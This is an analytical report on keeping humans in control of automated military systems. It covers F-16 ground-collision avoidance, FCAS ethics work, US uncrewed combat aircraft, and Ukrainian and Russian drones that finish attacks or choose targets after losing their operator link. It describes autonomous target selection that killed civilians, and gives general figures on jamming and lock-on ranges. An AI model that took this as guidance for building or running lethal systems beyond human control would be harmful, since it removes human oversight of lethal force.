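The designers ranked collision avoidance last among three requirements. Hobbs and colleagues, who give the examples below, consider this ranking critical to pilots' acceptance of the system.

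| Rank | Requirement | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Do no harm | The pilot can interrupt a recovery. The system does not act during air-to-air refuelling, at very low speed, or when equipment it relies on has failed. |
| 2 | Do not impede | The pilot can switch the system off or reduce its safety buffers. It does not act during landing. |
| 3 | Avoid collisions | The system pulls up when the recovery path meets the terrain, and stops when the aircraft will clear it. |

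The first requirement determines what the system does when it cannot rely on its inputs. If the navigation equipment failed and the system acted anyway, it might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The system therefore checks its own inputs. The FAA VAIL project, which explains the design of such systems, gives the example of one that disables itself when it cannot verify the aircraft's attitude. In contrast, Patriot's software and rules in 2003 treated a missing reply from a friendly aircraft's transponder as a reason to fire.

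Besides interrupting Auto GCAS or switching it off, the pilot can choose between two modes and start a recovery manually. The "norm" mode keeps adequate buffers for most flying, while the "min" mode shrinks them for low-level flight, which removes some protection. As a recovery approaches, two chevrons move towards each other on the head-up display, so a conscious pilot can see it coming.

The interrupt fits the German view that a pilot must always be able to overrule the machine, but it helps only a pilot who is awake. It could also harm a disoriented pilot, who may wrongly believe the aircraft is level and override the recovery. The designers accepted this risk when they ranked collision avoidance below the other two requirements.

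Boeing's 737 MAX airliner shows how badly automatic intervention can go without such precautions. Its flight software, acting on false readings from a single sensor, repeatedly pushed the nose down before two crashes in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people. Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, cite US investigators' criticism that crews were poorly trained and not given important information.

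### Thirteen pilots, and possibly more

Auto GCAS took about three decades to develop, partly because of what ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021) calls "fierce resistance from the pilot community". Air Combat Command reports that tests ending in 2010 produced 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. This is strong evidence that the manoeuvre works, although it is statistically compatible with a failure rate as high as about 1 in 560. The figure also doesn't show how often the system would take control unnecessarily in ordinary flying.

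The Air Force began fitting Auto GCAS to newer F-16s in September 2014, and it saved two pilots within four months, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. By 2023, Hobbs and Li credited it with saving 13 pilots in 12 F-16s. The system reached the F-35 in 2019.

The F-22 has a simpler version that uses a minimum altitude set by the pilot instead of a terrain map. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* reports that the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, counts one F-22 save, while the Air Force Safety Center counts three. In one of the disputed cases, in 2016, an alert sounded and the pilot recovered the aircraft himself. Including the F-22 saves brings the total to between 14 and 16 pilots saved.

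These totals omit figures a full assessment would need, such as the number of needless recoveries and the number of crashes the system failed to prevent. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 percent of F-16 deaths from flying into the ground, but Lyons and colleagues describe that figure as a design goal based on past accidents. The system cannot help when the pilot has switched it off or the aircraft doesn't carry it. Around 2022, about a third of the Air Force's F-16s still lacked it. Some older F-16s had analogue flight computers and needed new hardware to run the software.

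The US Navy waited longer. It has acknowledged that Auto GCAS could have prevented several fatal F/A-18 crashes over two decades, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing F/A-18 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Makes Strides* (2025). The Navy developed a related system for the Marine Corps' older F/A-18s, which warns the pilot and takes over only if the pilot doesn't respond. It cannot move the throttles, which are manual on these aircraft. *Test Squadrons Prove ATAWS Ready for Legacy Hornet Fleet* (Briggs, 2026) describes 64 test flights, including 16 to check for false warnings and recoveries, and a rollout planned for 2026. In September 2026, Aviation Week reported that the newer F/A-18s and the related EA-18G would also get an automatic system.

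### How pilots came to trust it

Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots and found that avoiding false alarms mattered most to them. One pilot in the research on the system thought a single needless recovery would probably make pilots turn it off. The test pilots also valued the system's reliability, its chevrons, and a manoeuvre that matched their training.

Test pilots know a system unusually well, so a larger study from 2015 to 2018 tracked how operational F-16 pilots received Auto GCAS. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) reports the first-year results, and *Trust Research in AFRL* (Lyons, 2021) summarises all three years. The activation rate in the table appears to be the share of pilots who had experienced a recovery.

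| | Survey responses | Interviews | Trust | Activation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 142 | 168 | Highly variable, moderate at best | About 10% |
| Year 2 | 100 | 131 | Moderate to high | About 20% |
| Year 3 | 77 | 103 | Very high and universal | About 34% |

In the first year, pilots knew little about the system, early errors caused uncertainty, and some units flew with it switched off. Trust then rose as pilots gained experience and heard about crashes it had prevented. The cockpit video of the student's recovery in 2016 became, in Lyons's words, "kind of legendary". Trust kept rising in the second year despite a new kind of nuisance activation, partly because pilots understood the problem and knew a fix was coming.

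Pilots' high trust in the system does not necessarily match its reliability. A dramatic video shows that the system can save a life but not how often it fails, and Lyons and colleagues had warned that pilots who overtrusted it might fly more aggressively. They were particularly concerned that pilots might use the chevrons to judge how close to the ground they could go. By the third year, pilots were using the chevrons in training and operations for strafing (diving to fire at targets on the ground). Lyons does not say whether this made them take more risks, but they were using a safety system for more than emergencies.

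### Would the same reasons justify automatic fire?

Auto GCAS only has to calculate whether an aircraft can still avoid the ground. The terrain is fixed, so the system can do this with physics, a map and one standard manoeuvre, and it needs no machine learning. A weapon system, by contrast, has to identify objects, often from ambiguous evidence and against an enemy trying to deceive it. The Patriot software predicted the Tornado's path well enough but misidentified the aircraft.

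Almost all pilots also share the system's goal of not hitting the ground. A weapon's operator, by contrast, may have good reasons not to attack even a correctly identified enemy, such as civilians nearby or a change in the commander's plan. The pilot also bears most of the risk of a faulty recovery and can switch the system off, while the people a weapon might hit by mistake have no say in its settings.

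Auto GCAS takes control for only seconds, but it matters more that the pilot can resume the mission afterwards. A missile launch also takes only seconds, yet a hit on the wrong aircraft cannot be undone. A needless pull-up usually does no lasting harm, although it may spoil an attack. In close formation it could cause a collision, which may be why some units switched the system off for formation flights.

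The difference in harm affects how certain a machine should be before it acts without permission. If a correct action prevents one harm and a mistaken action causes another, acting is worthwhile on average when:

probability that the danger is real > harm of a mistaken action / (harm of a mistaken action + harm of a missed danger)

If a crash is 1,000 times as bad as a needless pull-up, the system should take control once the probability of a crash exceeds about 0.1 percent. The designers of Auto GCAS required much more certainty than that, because pilots who got frequent false alarms would turn it off and lose its protection. If shooting down a friendly aircraft is three times as bad as letting a missile through, automatic fire is justified only when the probability that the target is a missile exceeds 75 percent. In the earlier Patriot illustration, with four false alarms for every nine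 real missiles, only 69 percent of the warnings were correct, so automatic fire would not be justified.

A pilot who doesn't react while diving at the ground is probably unconscious or unaware of the danger, so the lack of response is itself a reason for Auto GCAS to take over. But an air defence operator who doesn't veto a launch may be busy with another track, so the missing veto is not evidence that the target is hostile.

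Automatic missile evasion falls between the two. AIAA's *Air Force Demonstrates Missile Evasion Using Onboard Tactical AI* (2026) reports that US test pilots used AI aboard an experimental fighter to evade a simulated missile. As with Auto GCAS, the pilot wants to survive and can resume control afterwards. But the task is broader, because the missile manoeuvres too, and an enemy might learn to provoke false alarms to drive aircraft away from their targets.

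The case for Auto GCAS therefore gives little support to machines that fire on their own, except perhaps at incoming missiles when no friendly or civilian aircraft are nearby. It gives more support to machines that stop a person from firing. According to Eyer, Aegis already blocks a launch if a friendly aircraft answers its IFF query. If software wrongly blocks an attack on a building, the crew can usually check the target and try again. In air defence, a mistaken block may let a missile through, so the crew would need a way to override it within seconds.

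## Crewed fighters with uncrewed aircraft: FCAS and the US programme

Auto GCAS divides control of one aircraft between a pilot and a machine. Several air forces now want fighter pilots to lead uncrewed aircraft while flying their own. Like the swarm commander at Fort Campbell, such a pilot cannot attend to every vehicle, and has to lead them from a cockpit within range of enemy missiles.

Germany's work on the European Future Combat Air System (FCAS) led to a long public discussion of how a fighter pilot could stay in control of uncrewed aircraft, but the joint fighter at the centre of FCAS was abandoned in 2026. The US Air Force's equivalent uncrewed aircraft, called Collaborative Combat Aircraft, are already flying, and two types have fired missiles.

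### A fighter, its drones and a shared picture

Keisinger and Koch, of Airbus and the German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE, describe FCAS as a "system of systems" in which a new crewed fighter would fly with uncrewed aircraft called remote carriers. The remote carriers would protect the pilot and support the mission. A data network called the air combat cloud would give everyone on the mission relevant information in real time, and open interfaces would let existing aircraft join. France and Germany agreed to develop the system in 2017, and Spain joined in 2019. FCAS was to operate alongside the Eurofighter and the French Rafale from 2040, then replace them.

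In June 2026 Chancellor Friedrich Merz and President Emmanuel Macron gave up on the joint fighter (Rinke, 2026, *Germany and France drop joint fighter jet project*). Airbus and the French manufacturer Dassault had disagreed for months over control of the €100 billion project, and the two countries wanted different aircraft. Merz said Germany did not need a nuclear-capable jet that could land on a carrier. Officials were considering keeping the FCAS name for the remaining parts, such as the combat cloud.

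Germany has yet to choose a replacement. Airbus has formed a group with seven other German companies and several Spanish ones to keep working on a fighter (Singsit, 2026, *Airbus unveils Team Gen 6 to pursue next-gen fighter after FCAS collapse*). The existing FCAS contracts end in 2026 (Sprenger, 2026, *German, Spanish FCAS companies rally to preserve breakthrough fighter tech*). Defence minister Boris Pistorius expects a decision by the end of March 2027 (aero.de, 2026, *Pistorius*). Germany could join the fighter programme of Britain, Italy and Japan, or Airbus could develop an aircraft with other European partners for the early 2040s. By late November the government was considering Sweden and Spain as those partners, according to hartpunkt's *Kampfflugzeugentwicklung* (2026).

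Merz has also questioned whether a new crewed fighter still makes sense for Germany. That question matters more for human control than the choice of partners does, because the German proposals for keeping people in charge rely on a pilot flying near the drones.

### Searching the decision loop

Airbus and Fraunhofer set up a working group on the responsible use of technology. The group first met in September 2019, and its members came from ministries, the armed forces, universities, research institutes, political foundations and think tanks. Keisinger and Koch describe its aim as a system that a responsible human operator fully controls at all times, whatever the circumstances.

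FCAS Forum's *Protocol of the working-group on the responsible use of technologies* summarises an October 2020 meeting at which Thomas Grohs, the chief architect of FCAS at Airbus, took the group through the OODA loop, the cycle in which a pilot observes, orients, decides and acts. In the "observe" phase, software would combine sensor data into a picture of the situation, including its uncertainties. In "orient", it would help work out how to adapt the mission, for example after the loss of a supporting aircraft.

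Grohs was most cautious about "decide". He said there was no ethical guideline yet on how far the system could take decisions away from the operator, and suggested building in interruption points where a decision would be challenged. For "act", he wanted the system to make only low-level decisions itself, while more far-reaching ones might have to go to a higher level.

An interruption point would help most if it gave the pilot new information, such as evidence against the software's classification. A request for confirmation alone would use some of the available time, and confirming could become a habit, as approving did in the tests with eight combat drones.

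Koch later described the group's search in a joint interview with Ansgar Rieks, a former deputy chief of the German Air Force, published in Ethics and Armed Forces as *If you do without superior technologies, you forgo the ability to act*. He adds a fifth phase, assessment, after which the loop starts again. He considers the first two phases perhaps less critical, although someone still has to find out whether the AI's picture is true. For "decide" and "act", the group staged dilemmas using scenarios that the air force had to supply, and looked for technical ways to defuse them. Koch thinks an engineer faced with a forced choice between two terrible outcomes should ask why the system has no emergency brake.

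This approach may focus on the wrong part of the decision loop. The crews that shot down the Tornado, the Iranian airliner and the F/A-18 over the Red Sea misidentified the aircraft. They believed they were under attack, so firing did not seem a hard choice. An exercise built around hard choices will miss such errors unless it also includes choices that seem easy but rest on a mistaken view of the situation.

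### The Ethical AI Demonstrator

In April 2021 the group decided to build a simulator called the Ethical AI Demonstrator. *„Ethics-by-design“ für FCAS*, by Koch and Grohs, describes a scenario around the Swiss town of Affoltern. The mission is to destroy an enemy power relay station. A high-flying drone watches the area as the enemy gathers SA-22 air defence batteries and other ground units move nearby.

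The SA-22 is a Russian truck-mounted system armed with missiles and guns. It can track 40 targets, attack four at once, and launch a missile four to six seconds after acquiring a target. It is hard to identify from the air because its crew may cover the weapons with a tarpaulin, and many civilian and friendly military trucks look similar. Some SA-22s are on German-built trucks, so an operator who recognises the truck cannot tell from that alone whose it is.

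According to Koch, the demonstrator shows operators what AI can do, can barely do and cannot do in a specific military scenario. It also shows that an enemy can disrupt AI, and how software might help by quickly calculating the consequences of different actions. Koch and Grohs separate two things the operator has to judge: whether the picture matches the real situation, and whether the chosen action follows the rules. An operator could follow every rule and still attack a friendly truck because the picture was wrong.

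The scenario also limits how long an operator can spend checking. An SA-22 needs about five minutes to get ready to fire. If the software marked 12 trucks as possible batteries and the operator spent 30 seconds on each, checking them all would take six minutes. The operator would have to leave some unchecked, get help or keep aircraft out of range for longer.

The group discussed version 1.0 in October 2022 and version 2.0 in March 2023. Koch and Grohs also propose extending a larger demonstrator of the combat cloud so that the German Air Force could give feedback. They describe the scenario and plans but give no figures on how operators performed. Koch says the tool helps the air force, researchers and industry work out what to require from AI, a more modest aim than proving that operators can control it. To test control, researchers could include friendly trucks that the software wrongly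 labels as SA-22s and count how many the operators approve for attack.

### What Rieks and Koch argue

Rieks treats automation as a continuum. A system that is 100 percent automated is autonomous, while one at 98 percent is only highly automated and always involves a human decision. He thinks it makes no military sense to send out something he cannot control, even for a few minutes. Koch would rather avoid the word "autonomy", and asks whether anyone would call a coffee machine autonomous because it makes coffee by itself.

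The percentage does not show which decisions people still make, and neither does a single level of autonomy for a whole vehicle. The last 2 percent might be the choice of target or only the time of take-off.

In Koch's own example, a frigate's defences against sea-skimming missiles run fully automatically because the crew sees the threat so late. By Rieks's definition, they are autonomous while running. Koch points out that the commander chose to switch them on and would not do so during a sailing festival in Kiel, and that other people designed the system and set its parameters. This identifies the people responsible for an engagement but does not give any of them a way to stop it.

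Rieks also argues that people can stay in the loop only because AI processes the information for them. Without AI, he says, he would have fulfilled his responsibility completely but would lose every conflict. Some people draw the opposite conclusion, that a force that wants humans in the loop must do without AI because humans cannot keep up with its speed.

His argument is well supported when the software gathers facts the operator would otherwise have to hunt for. At Fort Campbell, the longest overload came while the commander was trying to count working vehicles. The argument is weaker when the software recommends a decision, because people in the experiments by Rovira and by Cummings and Guerlain made more mistakes when the recommendation was wrong.

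Rieks reports that the German Air Force has successfully tested AI in operational planning, and that the operators said they would always have made the choice it suggested. This made him hesitate, since a system that only suggests what people would choose anyway adds little. The agreement may also reflect automation bias if the operators saw the suggestion before forming their own view. Having them write down a plan first would show which explanation is right.

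Rieks wants the machine to work largely by itself, with a human who can always override it. Jamming and cyberattacks can cut the data link to a distant headquarters, so he relies on the pilot in the fighter to make the final decision. But an enemy may also jam the link between the fighter and its drones, and whether the pilot can still override them then depends on what they do after losing contact.

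### The Hudson, Überlingen and a truck in Berlin

Rieks supports the override by citing the Airbus that lost both engines after hitting birds over New York in January 2009. Captain Chesley Sullenberger landed it on the Hudson River, and all 155 people on board survived. Rieks thinks a machine would almost certainly have rejected a water landing.

Sullenberger had several advantages that the Patriot crews lacked. He knew what had failed, and he had the authority and the controls to act on it. He had about three and a half minutes between hitting the birds and reaching the water, and the aircraft's computers continued to protect against a stall. The case is good evidence for letting a well-informed person depart from the plan, but weaker evidence for letting someone override a machine they depend on for the facts.

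The collision over Überlingen in southern Germany in July 2002 supports the opposite conclusion. A Russian passenger jet and a cargo aircraft were on converging paths, and each carried a system that warns crews of an impending collision and coordinates their manoeuvres to avoid it. The Russian crew received an automated instruction to climb, and the cargo crew received one to descend. But an air traffic controller, working alone and under great pressure, told the Russian crew to descend. They obeyed him, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

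Rieks says the lesson has been to rely on the technology and, when in doubt, put people second. That is hard to reconcile with his view that a human should always be able to override the machine. The controller had the authority to intervene, but his equipment did not show him the instructions the crews had received from their collision-avoidance systems. More authority would not have helped him, because he did not meet the information condition for intervention.

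The accident also shows a danger specific to aircraft that work together. Each escape manoeuvre was safe only if the other crew made the matching one. Similarly, a pilot who turns one drone away from a target could send it into the path of another drone still following the original plan. The software would have to replan for the whole group after an override, or at least warn the pilot of the conflict.

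Rieks accepts that a machine may sometimes override a person, and he gives another case in which he is glad it did. In the 2016 attack on a Berlin Christmas market, the driver wanted to continue, but the truck stopped itself after the collision.

The cases fit together better if the right to override depends on the action. A person should always be able to stop a machine's attack, and a machine may sometimes be right to stop a person's. The Hudson landing supports giving people more freedom than this, because Sullenberger did something the machine would not have chosen. But he and the people on board bore most of the risk, while a pilot who orders an attack against the software's advice puts other people at risk.

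### Blamed for following, blamed for ignoring

Rieks describes a lose-lose situation for operators. If they follow bad advice from the AI, they may be told that an experienced officer should have known better, and if they ignore good advice, they may be told that they failed to use an excellent system the air force had bought. He wants the AI to indicate how certain it is, and he wants armed forces to expect its errors and learn from them, as aviation does with other errors.

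Suppose an operator and the software disagree 100 times, and the software is right in 70 of those cases. An operator who always followed the software would make 30 errors, compared with 70 for one who never did. Following it is the better policy, but a reviewer who sees only the 30 failures could fault the operator each time. To judge fairly, the reviewer would have to ask what the operator could have known and how reliable the software usually was in such conditions. Hawley objected on similar grounds to the reprimand that an Army board recommended after Lieutenant White's death.

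Showing operators how certain the software is would help only if that certainty were accurate. In the Tornado case, a confidence display based on the Patriot software's criteria might have made the Patriot crew more willing to fire. Operators would also need to see the evidence and what was missing from it, such as a second radar's view.

Rieks also points to how aviation handles responsibility. Regulators demand extremely low failure rates for the parts that safe flight depends on, and insurance covers the remaining risk. He finds the idea of approving AI in a similar way exciting, but admits that it becomes difficult for networks of connected systems. Insurance can compensate people after an accident without making the next one easier to stop.

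### Objections to the group's approach

Franz-Josef Overbeck, Germany's Catholic military bishop, warned at the 2020 meeting that the human decision-maker could easily disappear behind an autonomous system. He argued that if full autonomy were possible, nobody would feel responsible, and that killing is illegitimate when nobody can take responsibility for it. He asked where in the chain of decisions the human should be, and called this a personal question as well as a technical one.

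Overbeck and Rieks disagree about what ethics can offer engineers. Rieks wants clear criteria, because a technician cannot program anything vaguer. He sometimes wonders whether a measurable algorithm, developed with many experts, might be better than leaving the responsibility to one volatile person. Koch thinks software can already determine what complies with the law and the rules of engagement. Overbeck argues that recognising a norm does not replace conscience, which a person has to apply to each situation.

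Rieks's own insistence on an override gives Overbeck's argument some support. If engineers could write down every relevant criterion in advance, the human would have little reason to overrule a system that met them all. The override is useful partly because no such list will be complete, so the pilot needs enough time and information to notice what the list leaves out.

The group's founders, Airbus and Fraunhofer, were laying the technological foundations for FCAS, so they had an interest in concluding that good design could solve the ethical problems. They brought in outsiders and published summaries of the discussions, but a group that asks how to build a system responsibly may give less attention to whether anyone should build it. Others addressed that question more directly in the same issue as the interview. Catherine Connolly advocated a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons,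 and Jens Hälterlein and Jutta Weber wrote about the limits of ethical AI principles.

### The American aircraft

The US Air Force has ordered two types of Collaborative Combat Aircraft into production: General Atomics' FQ-42 Vengeance and Anduril's FQ-44 Fury. It plans to buy at least 500 by 2032, according to *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* (Rogoway, 2026). The Y in YFQ-42A marks a prototype.

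| Date | Aircraft | Event |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | YFQ-42A | First flight |
| October 2025 | YFQ-44A | First flight |
| Announced July 2026 | YFQ-44A | First missile launch by an aircraft in the programme |
| November 2026 | YFQ-42A | First launch from an internal weapons bay |

A human gives these aircraft their tasks. The Air Force began testing with operators on the ground, and by late November 2026 an F-22 pilot had also controlled an FQ-44 from the cockpit. The aircraft do most of the flying themselves, so the pilot of a crewed fighter can give one a task without steering it. Anduril described the YFQ-44A's first flight as semi-autonomous because the aircraft managed its own flight controls and throttle and returned to land at the push of a button.

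Both launches used the AIM-120, a radar-guided air-to-air missile. The first took place over the Mojave Desert, D'Urso (2026) reports in *YFQ-44A CCA Fires AIM-120 AMRAAM for the First Time*. General Ken Wilsbach, the Air Force's chief of staff, said the missile locked on to its target and tracked it, according to TechNews' *進度扳回一城，Anduril YFQ-44A 成功實彈試射 AIM-120* (2026). The YFQ-42A fired at what Stassis (2026) calls a "digital target" in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*.

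Before the second launch, the YFQ-42A flew with inert weapons. The Air Force used those flights to check the aircraft's handling, its data link with the weapon, and whether it carried out its operator's commands precisely. Such tests are necessary to show that the control and link work, which is one of the six conditions for intervention. Tests against a digital target in a closed range cannot show whether a busy pilot would notice that the software had mistaken a friendly aircraft for an enemy.

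### Mission software and flight software

The Air Force keeps the software that flies the aircraft separate from the software that carries out the mission. Flight software keeps the aircraft stable and within its physical limits. Mission software turns a task such as "search this area" into routes and actions, and coordinates with other aircraft. The two communicate through a standard government-owned interface. RTX's Collins Aerospace supplies mission software for the YFQ-42A, and Shield AI supplies it for the YFQ-44A.

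This separation lets the Air Force change the tactics without rewriting the software that keeps the aircraft in the air. It is also one answer to a problem Rieks raises. Aviation authorities are used to certifying systems that always respond to the same input in the same way, which some AI does not. He thinks the only solution is to let the AI work inside a "limiting box" that stops it when it does something it should not.

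Koch worries that such a box could prevent the AI from finding unexpected solutions. He recalls an AI that beat an expert at the board game Go with a move nobody expected, and says a box of rules would have prevented that victory. But the move was legal, so a box containing only the rules of Go, and not conventions about how to play, would have allowed it. Similarly, designers could forbid a drone from leaving its assigned area or firing without approval and still let it choose an unusual route.

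Flight software can provide only part of this box. It can block a turn that would overstress the wings, but launching a missile at a friendly aircraft may be safe for the aircraft that fires it. Limits on weapons therefore need other information, such as who is in the area and whether the pilot has approved the target.

### How many aircraft can one pilot lead?

In 2023 Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall gave a planning figure of 1,000 uncrewed aircraft, two for each of 500 crewed fighters. This ratio was a budgeting assumption, and pilots might be able to manage more or fewer. In the simulator studies that Cummings, Bruni and colleagues reviewed, one person could manage four or five combat drones while sitting at a desk with nothing else to fly.

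Suppose each drone needs a 10-second decision every two minutes, which takes about 8 percent of a person's time. An operator at a desk could then handle eight drones and stay below the 70 percent threshold for busy time. A fighter pilot who already spends half their time flying would have only 20 percent left before reaching that threshold, enough for two drones.

Pilots will also be busiest flying their own aircraft when the drones are likely to need their attention, such as during a missile attack. A realistic simulation would have to include an attack on the fighter just as a drone requests permission to fire.

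### Three ways to share one mission

Designers can divide the work between the pilot and the drones in several ways, which a hypothetical mission helps to show. A fighter pilot leads two drones against SA-22 batteries. One drone searches and the other carries missiles. The software labels a truck under a tarpaulin as an SA-22 with high confidence. The truck is friendly, and the pilot heard ten minutes earlier that a supply unit was moving through the area.

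With fixed levels of automation, the drones might fly and search by themselves but need the pilot's consent to fire. The pilot always knows who is responsible for what, which avoids the confusion over modes that led to Lieutenant White's death. But the pilot is consulted only at the end, to approve or refuse the attack, and must then remember the supply unit and connect it with the truck on the screen.

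Mixed initiative lets either the pilot or the software propose a change in who does what. The pilot could take over identification after spotting something odd, or hand the whole search to the software while evading a missile. The software could request help when its confidence was low. In this case, however, its confidence is high, so it would not request help, and a busy pilot may have no reason to check. Mixed initiative prevents the mistake only if the pilot or the software detects a problem.

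Matthew Johnson and colleagues developed coactive design for people working with robots. It begins with how the person and the robot depend on each other. For every step, designers consider what each can do alone and where the other could help. They then make sure each can see what the other is doing, predict what it will do next, and influence it. Here they would find that identification depends on knowledge only the pilot has. They could let the pilot mark the supply unit's route on the map as soon as the report arrived, so the software would flag any target near the route.

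| | Fixed levels | Mixed initiative | Coactive design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does what | Designers decide beforehand | Pilot or software can propose a change | Designers plan support for each step |
| When the pilot's knowledge can help | At the request to fire | When either notices a problem | As soon as the pilot has it |
| Main risk in this mission | Quick approval of a wrong label | Neither notices the problem | The pilot is too busy to mark the route |

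Rieks's proposal combines elements of the first two, since the machine does most of the work and the pilot can intervene at any time. Grohs's interruption points would come closer to coactive design if they let the pilot see the evidence for a classification and add to it.

Coactive design also adds to the pilot's workload. Marking a route takes time, and a pilot with six drones could not examine the reasons behind every action. Designers would have to reserve this support for the steps where the pilot's knowledge is most likely to change the outcome, such as identifying a target before an attack. Even then, the mark on the map protects the supply unit only if it reaches the drone before the missile is launched.

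## Attack drones that lose contact with their operators

An operator can correct a drone only while the link between them works. In the war in Ukraine, both armies routinely jam these links, and drone makers have responded with software that lets a drone finish an attack a person has started, even if the signal drops. After the signal drops, nobody can call off the attack.

### Why jamming leads to autonomy

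Many small attack drones in Ukraine are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers into the target by watching live video from the drone's camera. The pilot needs a good link until impact, but the link is most likely to fail in the last stretch of the flight.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, interviewed Ukrainian officials and drone makers for *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025). They described portable Russian jammers that block signals within 200 to 300 metres of a valuable vehicle or position, and larger ones that cover far wider areas. Ukraine's own jammers interfere with its drones too. Hills and buildings can also block the signal, and delays of two to three seconds make a moving vehicle hard to hit.

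Terminal guidance lets the pilot give the last necessary input before the drone comes within range of a local jammer. The pilot flies until the target is in view, marks it on the screen and hands over control. A small onboard computer then tracks the target through the camera and steers the drone into it. The Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics sells a module for this called Underdog. Early versions could take control 400 metres from the target, and by summer 2025 this had increased to 2,000 metres, according to The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025).

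Some drones withstand jamming without autonomy by trailing a fibre-optic cable that carries the video and commands, so the pilot can still turn the drone away in the last second. The cable limits how far the drone can fly, and it can snag. Bohdan, a frontline pilot who spoke to Euromaidan Press, expected cable drones to become more common. His unit had tested AI targeting, which he called "raw, unfinished tech" that worked poorly against moving vehicles.

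### One attack, step by step

The New York Times followed a Ukrainian pilot, Lipa, and his navigator, Bober, in an attack near the occupied village of Borysivka. A surveillance drone had found signs that a Russian drone team was using abandoned warehouses there. Jamming had already stopped another pilot's two attempts to hit the site with ordinary quadcopters. Lipa had a Bumblebee, a quadcopter with terminal guidance. It came from a venture led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google.

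The two men made every decision about the target. They flew the drone above the village, pointed its camera at the eastern side of one building, compared the picture with a digital map and agreed that it was the target. Lipa then flipped a switch, and the Bumblebee dived. It lost its link to the operators on the way down, but its software kept adjusting its heading and speed to stay on the building, and it exploded against an outside wall. Another drone filmed the result, but it was unclear whether the strike had hurt any soldiers.

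The crew could no longer stop the drone once the link failed, some time before the impact. If someone had walked out of the building during that time, the crew might have seen it on the other drone's video but could not have intervened.

When the link holds, an operator can take back control of the same kind of system. A NORDA test pilot locked an unarmed drone onto a moving car, took his hands off the controls, and twice took over again just before it would have hit the windshield. The test was in daylight with a single car on an open road. In traffic, the software would also have to keep tracking the right vehicle, and an error could switch the drone to another target without anyone choosing it.

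The distance at which the pilot hands over control determines how long a drone may fly unsupervised. Suppose the pilot locks on from 2,000 metres and the drone flies at 25 metres per second, reaching the target in 80 seconds. If a jammer cuts the link 300 metres from the target, the pilot can call the drone off during the first 68 seconds but not the last 12. If the link fails just after lock-on, all 80 seconds are unsupervised, and a person on foot can cover about 110 metres in that time. With the older 400-metre version, the unsupervised flight could last no more than 16 seconds. A longer lock-on range gets the drone past more jammers, but it also leaves more time for the situation to change after the pilot has chosen the target.

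Armies have long fired shells that they cannot recall. A drone that loses contact while diving at a building its crew has just examined is not obviously worse, since a shell may be in the air for just as long. The comparison fails if the drone flies without contact for much longer, or if nobody has examined the target.

### Hit rates and scale

Most published hit rates come from people with a reason to favour a particular number, and the rates do not all measure the same thing. DroneXL (2026), a trade site, repeats two figures from the New York Times investigation. Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* gives a Russian estimate.

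| Rate | What it describes | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 10–20%, rising to 70–80% | Drone strikes without and with autonomous navigation | CSIS, from its interviews |
| Over 70% | Direct hits by the Bumblebee | The maker's sales pamphlet, via DroneXL |
| Over 80% | "Success" of the Hornet, a larger fixed-wing drone | A Russian Telegram channel, via Modern Ghana |
| Up to 95% | Hits by the Merops interceptor on Shahed-type attack drones | Mykhailo Fedorov, then a Ukrainian deputy prime minister, via DroneXL |

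CSIS's comparison is the most useful because it has a baseline, but that baseline varies with the pilot's skill. Its interviewees said highly skilled pilots succeed 30 to 50 percent of the time without help, so for them the software roughly doubles the rate. CSIS also counts a hit within a "reasonable radius" as a success, though such a hit may disable a tank without destroying it.

A success rate for drones that have locked on would also be higher than one for all drones launched. If 70 percent of locked-on drones hit, but only 60 percent of those launched get close enough to lock on, 42 percent of launches succeed. A Ukrainian captain who works with these weapons told The New York Times that they tend to be less accurate than weapons under skilled human control. The gain for an average pilot still seems large. CSIS reports that a target that used to take eight or nine drones often takes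 one or two.

Ukraine's use of AI-enhanced drones has grown quickly. It began buying 10,000 of them in 2024, about 0.5 percent of the nearly two million drones it acquired that year. Kateryna Bondar, a CSIS researcher, estimated that the military wanted AI guidance on at least half the drones it bought in 2025, which Breaking Defense (2025) put at about a million. Known deliveries were far lower. NORDA had supplied more than 50,000 modules by the end of the year, and DroneXL reports over 30,000 AI-enhanced weapons from another company, X-Drone. Drones under full human control were still far more common.

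By the summer of 2026, AI guidance had spread to longer-range drones (Axe, 2026, *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*). A defence source told Janes that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in three months, and that most of the strikes used AI guidance and targeting (Rozouvan, 2026, *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*). The Hornet can detect and track targets, but the source did not say how often a person confirmed the target before a strike.

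### When software also picks the target

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone killed three civilians near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Ukrainian commanders and investigators said that operators had programmed the drone to fly to the station, and that its software then selected the exact target, most likely propane tanks (Kramer, 2026, *A drone killed three Ukrainians*). Bondar said it would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such software killing civilians.

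The evidence comes from the Ukrainian side but includes physical remains. Meduza (2026) reports that the drones had cameras and Nvidia minicomputers but no antennas for an operator's signals, and that none of the half-dozen in the group was transmitting. Investigators read unencrypted terrain images and code on the computer, and Nvidia confirmed the computer's model from photographs of similar wreckage. The drones were designed without a link to an operator, so nobody could intervene after launch.

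Ukraine said the drones that hit Russian aircraft in June 2025 used AI to find and strike their targets when they lost signal, according to Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI*. X-Drone has built quadcopters that can attack soldiers with or without a person's approval. The pilot can abort an attack that the software has selected, but if communications fail, the drones could hunt for targets without a pilot. The New York Times could not establish whether this had happened.

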